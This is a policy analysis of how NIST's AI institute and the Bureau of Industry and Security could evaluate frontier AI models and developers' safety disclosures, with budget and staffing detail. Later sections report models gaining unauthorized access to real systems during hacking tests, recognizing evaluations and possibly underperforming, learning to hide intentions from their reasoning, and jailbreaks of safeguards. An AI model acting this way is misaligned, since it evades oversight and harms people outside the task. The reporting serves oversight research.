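
The most recent draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, was published on 24 November 2026 and addresses a gap in the tests of Claude. It covers studies of "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The institutes had recommended such studies for biology two years earlier. Comments on the draft are due by 22 February 2027, so a final version is still some time away.

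This work suits a small team at NIST, which has long written voluntary standards. A good testing method can also improve evaluations that others fund. But the work is slow, and AI companies released several generations of models while the institute moved from a test of laboratory knowledge to draft advice on measuring uplift.

### Chinese models

Under Trump the institute gave more attention to foreign AI. NIST says its duties now include comparing American and "adversary" systems, tracking how widely other countries' systems are used, checking those foreign systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies. Its evaluations of dangerous capabilities are to be unclassified and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

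NIST's list of the institute's news includes a series of such evaluations. The institute first evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later evaluated two models from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI: GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, and GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and both GLM models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. An office with no legal powers can therefore test them without the developer's agreement, for as long as it likes, and publish the results without risking its access to the company's next model. But tests of models that are already public come too late to influence their release. They can only inform people who are deciding whether to use the models, or officials who want to know how advanced China's AI is.

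The government is a large buyer of AI, and the institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Under the agreement, the institute will help evaluate models at the purchasing stage for USAi, a federal AI service. If the government refuses to buy models that do badly, these evaluations could have more practical effect than a public report does.

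### DualChem and Scale AI

The institute has also turned to private organizations for help, signing a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, and later one with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot pay its partner.

The partnership with Scale began in February 2025 and produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to start.

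DualChem tests models with realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. It measures how much help a novice could get and whether the model's caution matches the danger. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. Their judgments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and offered little benefit. They usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

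DualChem was useful to an office of this size because it provided a specialized test that would otherwise have taken a large share of the staff's time. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about.

Scale has an interest in saying so, since it sells testing services to governments and companies. The first benchmark came 20 months after the agreement, which suggests that outside help does not make the work quick, although nobody has reported how much of that time Scale and the institute spent on it. The partnership also covers only part of the job, since Fenkell himself said that the government would have to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. The institute still needs someone who knows enough chemistry, or knows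 whom to ask, to judge whether a score of 67% is cause for concern.

### Three heads in four months

The institute's leadership became unstable as its work was attracting more attention. In April 2026 the Trump administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science who had been advising the deputy commerce secretary.

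Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, when Raman was running both the institute and NIST, which had a budget of more than a billion dollars.

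A larger appropriation would not have prevented any of this. It might have been hard to spend well, because a new director usually wants a say in whom to hire and which tests to build.

### The missing reports

In August, members of Congress began asking why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

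That description is too sweeping, because the institute was still publishing some work, including evaluations of Chinese models, while Congress was asking about the reports it had withheld. NIST's list includes the guidance of October and November and the assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that did not exist until mid-August. It also includes a joint exercise with the British institute, listed between the two GLM assessments.

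The institute may still have tested models without publishing a report. In October Reuters described it as part of the administration's system for testing frontier models before release, and officials may have been receiving results that the public could not see. There can be good reasons to keep results secret, such as preventing others from using a jailbreak before the developer has fixed the problem. But outsiders cannot judge whether secret tests are any good, and the 2024 reports show that the institutes could describe their results without giving the details of an attack.

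### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

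Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. NIST's reputation rests on measurements that people of any party can accept, and a test result is less useful if readers suspect somebody edited it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

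Others think that being closer to the president would give the institute more influence and perhaps more money. This view has some support. Kratsios had told lawmakers that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and Trump had already asked Congress to raise its budget to $28.0 million. The White House may also respond faster to a warning about a dangerous model than a secretary with many other concerns would. However, Congress still controls the money, and the White House had requested an increase without taking over the staff.

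The new arrangement does not fully explain the missing reports, because Congress was asking about them two months before news of the planned move. But the White House may have been involved earlier. The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute around April, the month it lost its new director.

The institute had some distance from the White House and a habit of publishing its methods, but it never had the independence of a court or the Federal Reserve. Lutnick could rename it and change its priorities in 2025 without asking Congress. Its credibility would suffer more if it stopped publishing its methods than if it lost its distance from the White House, because outsiders can check a published test no matter whom the testers report to.

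### The reach of a small team

A small team could run the 2024 evaluations because much of the work was reusable. The institute gave o1 the same hacking challenges, biology questions and machine-learning tasks that it had used on Claude. Once the software worked, testing another model mainly took computing time and some repairs. An office can cover many models this way until the tests become too easy and people have to write new ones.

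US AISI and UK AISI put off work that was harder to automate. They suggested laboratory studies with human participants, realistic tests of serious misuse, longer attempts to break safeguards, and monitoring after release. Each would occupy scarce experts for longer than a run of 40 ready-made challenges.

The institute's published evaluations measured models directly. They did not cover whether a developer had protected its weights as it claimed, or whether its own red-teaming was thorough enough to trust. Companies had to report on both under Biden's order, and an automated benchmark is of little use for judging either.

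## What could the Bureau of Industry and Security do with the reports it was to collect?

BIS was to receive developers' accounts of their security and red-teaming, which no benchmark could check. Its existing staff could send a questionnaire, compel companies to reply, and follow up on missing answers. But BIS told Congress it did not yet have the technical expertise to judge the answers. It requested $8.892 million and ten positions for the AI order, and Congress funded none of the request. Money was only part of the problem, because BIS already had many unfilled jobs when Biden signed the order.

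### The request for ten people

In March 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security requested $223.4 million for fiscal 2025, 4% of it for work under the AI order. The bureau planned to divide the AI money between two units. Export Administration, which licenses exports and surveys American industry, would handle the reports from developers and owners of large computing clusters. The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which looks for foreign threats in the technology Americans buy, would handle the cloud companies' reports on their foreign customers. The table shows the planned spending in millions of dollars.

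| | Developer and cluster reports | Cloud-customer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 3 | 7 |
| Person-years in the first year | 2 | 5 |
| Pay and benefits | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Services from outside the government | 4.81 | 1.23 |
| Services from other federal agencies | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Rent, travel, equipment and other costs | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Total | 5.61 | 3.29 |

For the developer reports, BIS wanted one senior trade and industry analyst, on a salary of $157,982, and two junior ones, on $112,425 each. For the cloud reports, it wanted a policy writer, four investigation and compliance specialists, and two intelligence researchers. Going by their titles, none of the ten positions was for a machine-learning specialist, a biologist or a computer-security engineer.

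Trade and industry analysts are well suited to the surveys BIS usually runs. In recent years it has surveyed the microelectronics, health care and civil space industries about matters such as their foreign suppliers, workforce and finances. Such an analyst could probably work out whether American companies were building enough frontier models for the military's needs, which was one of BIS's reasons for wanting the reports. It takes different knowledge to judge whether a developer's red-teaming would have caught a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

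BIS planned to buy most of its expertise, with 86% of the money for developer reports going to outside services. It listed three needs: data and tools for analyzing the industry, a team to assess compliance with the survey, and a secure way to collect companies' confidential information regularly. Some of the contractors could have been machine-learning specialists, since contractors can pay higher salaries than the civil service. But BIS did not commit to hiring any such specialists, and the needs it listed are more relevant to studying an industry than a model.

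BIS could have spent the $0.33 million for services from other agencies on help from NIST or the national laboratories, though it did not say that it would. That amount would have paid for about two person-years of work at the average cost of the AI staff NIST wanted to hire that year. The institute might also have read some reports without charge, but it had few people to spare.

The cloud team was to be more than twice the size of the developer team, even though developers had to report on more technical matters. One likely reason is that BIS expected to police the cloud companies. It predicted that investigations would become more complex and that growth in the program's budget "could be non-linear", but it projected increases of only 2% a year, to $3.6 million in 2029.

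### The warning to Congress

BIS had to tell Congress what would happen if it did not get the money. For the developer and cluster reports, it said it "will be unable to implement requirements under Section 4.2", and it repeated this for every year to 2029. It gave a milder warning about the cloud reports, saying it could not do that work "without a decrease to other mission requirements".

The stronger warning was not literally true, because BIS acted without the extra money. It had already sent developers its compulsory survey and proposed a cloud rule in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule on quarterly reports. Questionnaires and rules mainly require lawyers and survey staff, and BIS had both.

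The warning makes more sense if it was about analysis. BIS said the money would let it "continuously support" recurring analysis of AI as the technology advanced and potentially threatened national security. Without the money, BIS could still collect a set of answers, but it might not be able to study a new set every quarter. That would support the argument that underfunding limits oversight, although BIS had the same reason as NIST to make a refusal of funding sound dire.

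### Cuts to the survey program

In the same budget, BIS proposed to cut $3.944 million from its contracts for surveys under the Defense Production Act, the law it was using to make developers report. It attributed this cut to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a 2023 law that limited federal spending. It also proposed to cut $9.0 million from the office that would handle cloud reports and $5.3 million from computing and telecommunications. Together, the three cuts exactly matched the $18.2 million rise in the cost of its existing programs.

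The survey cut did not single out AI. BIS wanted to replace its large industry studies with smaller, cheaper ones, and it would have had new contract money for the AI reports if Congress had approved the whole budget. But most of that money would only have replaced what the survey program was losing:

$$\$4.806\ \text{million}-\$3.944\ \text{million}=\$0.862\ \text{million}$$

BIS also said that, without the cut, it could move contractors to additional surveys as needed. It was therefore giving up some contractors it might have used for an AI survey that Congress had not funded.

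The program was also slow. An industry study typically took 24 to 36 months to cover the survey, the analysis and a final report with recommendations. A study that began with the survey of January 2024 would have ended between January 2026 and January 2027, by which time developers would have replaced the models it described. BIS hoped smaller studies would be quicker, but its proposed rule called for new information every three months.

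The cloud office would have received $3.3 million for the AI order but lost $9.0 million from other work. The lost money included funding for a secure facility where its staff could handle classified information, and for contractors who were filling gaps while BIS recruited permanent staff. BIS promised that the office's core work would not suffer, but it also predicted that reviews "will take longer" in shared classified space. Sharing space could also have slowed work on the cloud reports, because BIS intended to combine them with intelligence about foreign hackers.

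### What Congress gave BIS

The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 left both NIST's and BIS's AI requests unfunded. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit, the resolution allowed BIS to spend the same amounts as in 2024, when its budget was $191.0 million. BIS therefore received no increase for the AI order but still had to cover rising costs, which gave it a reason to cut its survey contracts anyway.

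BIS could have paid for the AI work by taking money from other programs. The $8.892 million was less than 5% of its budget. But its other work included controlling exports of advanced chips to China and enforcing sanctions on Russia, and few officials would have wanted to weaken either in order to study reports from American companies.

### Empty jobs

BIS also had trouble filling the positions it already had money for. In fiscal 2023 it had 585 funded positions but only 415 full-time equivalents, or 71% of the person-years a full staff would have provided. The table combines the figures in BIS's budget request with GAO's count of vacancies a year later.

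| Unit | Positions | Person-years worked in 2023 | Vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 218 | 191 | 14 |
| Export Enforcement | 247 | 203 | 19 |
| Management and Policy Coordination | 120 | 21 | 19 |
| Total | 585 | 415 | 52 |

The office that was to handle the cloud reports is part of Management and Policy Coordination, the unit with 21 person-years. That figure is low partly because Congress had funded 104 of the unit's 120 positions only that year. Contractors did much of the work in the meantime. In 2023 the unit spent $14.4 million on services from outside the government and $3.0 million on the salaries of permanent staff.

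The shortage had eased by the end of September 2024. BIS had filled 56 of its empty permanent jobs with temporary staff, whom Congress had originally funded after Russia invaded Ukraine. The cloud office still had 18 vacancies among its 104 positions. Those 18 vacancies were more than twice the number of people BIS wanted for the cloud reports. The jobs had other duties, but BIS could have filled some of them with people to work on cloud reporting. This is consistent with its milder warning to Congress.

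Vacancies are a weaker explanation for the lack of people to read developers' reports. Export Administration filled 88% of its possible person-years in 2023 and had only 14 vacancies a year later. It could perhaps have hired three analysts into those vacancies, but that would not have covered the $4.8 million for outside services, which made up most of the request.

BIS also carried $10.3 million in unspent money into fiscal 2024, more than it later requested for the AI order, although it may already have had plans for that money. By the end of the year it had only $1.1 million left to carry forward, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. Unfilled jobs were a serious constraint when Biden signed the order, but a year later BIS had filled most of them and spent nearly all its money.

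### Growth without a plan

On budget and staffing figures alone, it is hard to say that Congress had neglected BIS. The bureau's appropriation roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, rising by about $97 million, or by 52% after inflation. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585.

Almost none of the new positions, however, went to Export Administration, the unit Biden assigned to receive the developer reports. Of the 182 added, 104 went to the new technology office and 76 to Export Enforcement, which investigates smuggling and other violations. Export Administration had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Even without the reports, its work had grown, because the number of license applications it processed each year rose by about half, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

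GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. BIS had last made one in 2016, to guide its budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2022, but its budget requests for those years never mentioned the plan. The employees who had worked on it had left BIS, and nobody there could tell the auditors whether anyone had used it. BIS officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

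Each year BIS decided how many positions to request, but it gave GAO no documents or analysis to explain the numbers. In March 2024, the same month as the AI request, another part of the Commerce Department assessed BIS's workload and concluded that BIS needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS said the assessment had used a staffing model, but it did not give GAO the model. BIS also told GAO that legal limits on spending often forced it to cut its requests substantially.

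The ten positions BIS requested for the AI order may therefore reflect what it thought it could get rather than what it thought the work required. The true need may have been much greater than $8.892 million, which would strengthen the argument from underfunding, but BIS never published a calculation that would let anyone check. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed.

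### Blocked money and departures

BIS lost money and people soon after Trump revoked the AI order. Congress had designated $20.0 million of BIS's 2025 budget as emergency spending, and in March 2025 the White House budget office said it would block this money, as Axios reported. That left BIS with $171 million, according to Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, who called the cuts illegal in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025). BIS had estimated that its existing programs would cost $209.2 million that year, so it was 18% short:

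$$\frac{209.2-171.0}{209.2}\approx 18\%$$

A congressional committee wrote to Russell Vought, the White House budget director, on 26 March to ask how BIS was supposed to protect national security without the money. He had not replied by 21 April, according to Gibson Dunn (2025). By then, most of BIS's senior leaders had taken what the law firm describes as forced early retirement.

More people left over the following year. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation republished by Transport Topics, found turnover of nearly 20% among the staff who write export rules and license exports. The reporters checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website and spoke to more than 20 people. They also cited federal personnel data showing that BIS as a whole had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. If BIS started with the 533 people implied by GAO's count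 of vacancies, it had about 430 left, slightly more than the 415 person-years it had in 2023.

The office that would have handled the cloud reports fared worst. About half of its roughly 85 people had left or been pushed out, including its director and deputy director. In Export Administration, 10 of the 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked.

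Congress had not ordered these departures, and some of the licensing delays had little to do with staff numbers. Bloomberg's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors had rarely done. BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025 than the year before. The person familiar with its operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and pointed instead to the 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

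### More money for enforcement

Trump has since tried to make BIS much larger, mainly by hiring investigators. For fiscal 2026 he requested $303 million, an increase of $112 million. Of the increase, $106 million was for 226 enforcement positions, including 193 special agents. BIS argued that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with six to ten for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The remaining $6 million would pay for 19 technical staff, such as engineers, chemists and biologists, to support the investigators.

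The House Appropriations Committee's bill would have provided the full $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The Senate committee approved $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The committees settled on $235 million, $44 million (23%) more than in 2025 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*). The lawyer McPherson (2026) expected the money to support licensing and compliance as well as enforcement.

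Enforcement received about 82% of BIS's $44 million funding increase. The enforcement unit had $86.0 million and 247 positions in 2024. In fiscal 2026 it had $122 million and 299 positions, according to Kessler's prepared testimony to Congress in July (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Bloomberg's report mentioned "hundreds" of new enforcement jobs, but the increase from 2024 to Kessler's 2026 figure is only 52. BIS nevertheless describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel during 2026 in its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*.

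For fiscal 2027, Trump asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS, nearly twice as many positions as it had in 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the plan includes 290 more enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. His argument has some force, since BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But it doesn't apply to analysts who read safety reports, because their work would bring in no money.

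The House Appropriations Committee's bill would grant the full $450 million, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. Until Congress settles the final amount, BIS is working under the same continuing resolution as NIST.

A larger BIS would not necessarily be better at studying AI developers. Kessler requested no increase for the technology office because he expected its workload to remain steady. The office was concentrating on a rule to keep Chinese and other adversaries' technology out of American cars. He wanted $20 million more for Export Administration to investigate whether imports threaten national security. Trump has used these investigations to justify tariffs, and they belong to the same group of duties as the industry surveys. The $20 million is more than twice what BIS had requested for the AI order.

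In November 2026, CBS News also reported, in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that former Commerce officials claimed the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observes that the department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Less engagement could make technical reports harder to use, because staff often need to ask a company what its answers mean.

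BIS can still send compulsory surveys under the Defense Production Act, and it listed them among its regular duties in its 2026 budget request. Kessler also wants 38 more engineers and technical experts, almost four times the number of people BIS once sought for the AI order. They would testify in criminal cases and decide whether particular exports need a license.

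## How much work does it take to use a developer's full disclosure?

An expert could read a frontier developer's report, ask about the gaps and write a summary in roughly 60 hours. Checking whether the report is accurate takes far longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent about 1,100 staff hours in 2026 on one question at one company. With two full-time analysts, BIS could have read every report it expected to receive but checked very few of them.

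The best-documented attempt by outsiders to use a full disclosure is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or the training data of later models. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the report that included the passages it planned to withhold from the public. It later shared an internal critique and samples of its test data. METR finished its review on 28 October, ten weeks after it started, and agreed that the risk was low.

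### Receiving and reading the report

An agency first needs a secure place to keep the report, because details of how a company trains its models and guards their weights are valuable to competitors and thieves. Secure storage requires computer-security staff, an encrypted system that records who opens each file, and rules about who may open it. BIS had not settled these matters by September 2024, when it called the information "extremely sensitive" in a proposed rule (cataloged in AGORA) and asked the public how to collect and store it.

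Anthropic at first shared its draft report with only a small team at METR, who could not discuss it with most of their colleagues until later. This lowers the risk of a leak but also keeps the report from people who might spot a mistake. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another arrangement, which Anthropic tried in October 2026, giving six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices. This lets outsiders study confidential material without removing it from the company, though a government agency would still need its own records.

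Reading a developer's full disclosure requires little equipment but several kinds of expertise. Developers publish a long safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an online archive page. Such cards cover hacking, biology, AI research and the model's own conduct, so one reader is unlikely to be able to judge every section. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 65 pages on misaligned models alone, organized around eight main claims.

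A good reader can find serious faults in a disclosure without testing the model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Spotting these problems required knowledge of survey methods as well as AI.

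### Asking follow-up questions

During the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

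BIS could have asked the same question and required an answer within 30 days. METR's checklist is public, so even BIS's planned trade analysts could have copied and sent it, but they would have needed a machine-learning specialist to tell them that the answer "negligible" was worth challenging.

### Checking the claims

Some claims concern events inside the company and can't be settled by reading the disclosure carefully or testing the model. METR wanted to know how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Anthropic shared its estimates and methods, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

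Using a developer's full disclosure is closer to auditing than to laboratory work. It takes people who can interview engineers and search large computer records, and either the company's permission or a law that compels it to give them access. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

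Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no further incidents of similar severity. A person reading one transcript a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read all 9.2 million. An agency would also have to use AI, and decide whether to trust the developer's own model to look for evidence against the developer.

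The 1,100 hours went into a deeper check of this kind. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the effort as about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. With a 40-hour week, that comes to

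$$2.5\times 11\times 40 = 1{,}100\ \text{hours}$$

Even then, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. BIS would have had more authority here, since the Defense Production Act lets the government inspect records and premises, but BIS lacked people who knew which records to inspect.

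### Running the tests again

A light test of a model can be fairly quick if the developer cooperates. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. With ten business days of access to the model and its written reasoning, it then ran a few tests of its own, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR used these tests mainly to supplement what Anthropic had told it.

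Such a test yields modest conclusions. METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement in the next version, Mythos 5.2, on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

Testers can also go beyond what the developer tried. For Claude Opus 5, the British AI Security Institute supplied tests on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model can practice attacks. Anthropic reported these alongside five evaluations of its own, and found that Opus 5 was better than an earlier model at finding software flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. An office that wants to run such tests needs software engineers, hacking specialists and an isolated network. It does not have to build everything itself, since the institute said in June 2026 that it was releasing parts of its evaluation software for others to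 use.

The isolated network matters because the tests themselves can cause harm. When the British institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, it left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An office that cuts spending on equipment or supervision could cause a similar incident.

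The table sorts the main questions an agency might have by the work needed to answer them.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Has the developer skipped an important test? | Read the report |
| Is it planning a much larger training run? | Read the report |
| Does it lack basic protection for its weights? | Read the report |
| Does that protection work? | Inspect the systems or try to break in |
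| Did training teach the model to hide its reasoning? | Question staff and examine records |
| Can the model do more than the developer found? | Test the model |
| Will its safeguards stop a skilled attacker? | Test the model |

The first three answers are useful, and an agency could get them with little work. A missing biology test or an unguarded copy of the weights is a good reason to call the company the same day. What an agency learns from reading a disclosure also depends on the developer being honest and thorough, whereas hands-on testing can find things the developer does not know. According to the UK government, the British institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which an agency could not have learned from a description of the safeguards.

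### From results to a decision

A test score is of little use for judging danger until someone compares it with what attackers can already do. Opus 5's improvement at finding software flaws matters a great deal if foreign hackers are short of people who can find them, but less if they already have plenty of flaws and struggle to exploit them. This comparison requires analysts with security clearances, a place to handle classified material, and regular contact with intelligence agencies. The UK government says staff from the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies work closely with its AI institute.

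Experts can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. METR had a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

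Sometimes a developer discloses a test result but nobody has said what result would be alarming. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people use it in demanding scientific exercises, one of them on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have changed it. An agency that gets such a report must choose its own number, ideally before seeing the results.

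Finally, the findings have to reach someone with the power to respond. Bike4Mind notes that customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US export-control directive, so the government can sometimes act against a particular model. The people who decide this need a short summary of the evidence, including how uncertain it is, from someone they trust.

In its proposed rule, BIS promised companies confidentiality under the Defense Production Act but set out no way for the institute's testers to see the companies' answers. BIS was used to sharing its analysis, since it carries out its other surveys for agencies such as the Defense Department, but it would still have had to agree with the institute on who could read which answers.

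### Models that recognize a test

Evaluations have become harder to interpret because models often recognize them. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. If it writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, a tester can take that into account. But METR warned in 2025 that Opus 4 might have learned to recognize tests without saying so, and thought Anthropic was too confident that this had not distorted its results. Anthropic reported significant rates of such awareness in the Mythos 5 system card and said the model did not always express it.

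Anthropic now looks inside the model for signs that it believes it is being tested. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far that belief seems to shape what the model does. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts in one set of audits scored high enough to link the belief to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the model's behavior changed as a result. The system card therefore shows that the problem is common, but not whether the model is more dangerous than it looks.

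This makes a report harder to check. To use the tools, testers need access to the model's internal workings, which ordinary customers don't have. Without it, they can build more realistic tasks, or compare results across versions of the same task that look more or less like a test. Both take longer than running a ready-made benchmark.

Statistical uncertainty is also a problem. METR's best estimate in the 1,100-hour study was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. One calculation, based on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open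 to several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. More hours would probably have narrowed the range, but some of the uncertainty came from not knowing what benchmark scores mean for real work.

Real-world events sometimes change a judgment more than another test does. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said it was less certain after the hacking-test incidents, and it repeated this reason in the system card for Mythos 5.1. An agency that had approved the earlier reasoning would have had to review it again.

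### Sixty hours for each filing

A rough calculation shows how much of this BIS could have done. Suppose that 15 companies had to report, the most that BIS expected, and that each filed every quarter. That makes 60 filings a year. BIS's request provided for two full-time equivalents to handle them. If each worked 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave, and did nothing else, the time for each filing would be

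$$\frac{2\times 1{,}800}{15\times 4}=60\ \text{hours}$$

Suppose also that each filing was as long as the 319-page system card and that an analyst could read 20 pages an hour. The other figures in this table are guesses at what a competent reviewer would need.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Log and store the filing, and check that it is complete | 4 |
| Read it | 16 |
| Compare it with the previous filing and write questions | 12 |
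| Study the answers and ask for clarification | 12 |
| Write a summary and brief other officials | 12 |
| Total | 56 |

The two analysts therefore have just enough time for reading and questioning, but not for testing. Two people working full time through METR's ten days of access to Mythos 5.1 would have spent 160 hours, the time allowed for almost three filings. A study like METR's at Anthropic would have taken 31% of the two analysts' year, so three such studies would have left them little time for anything else.

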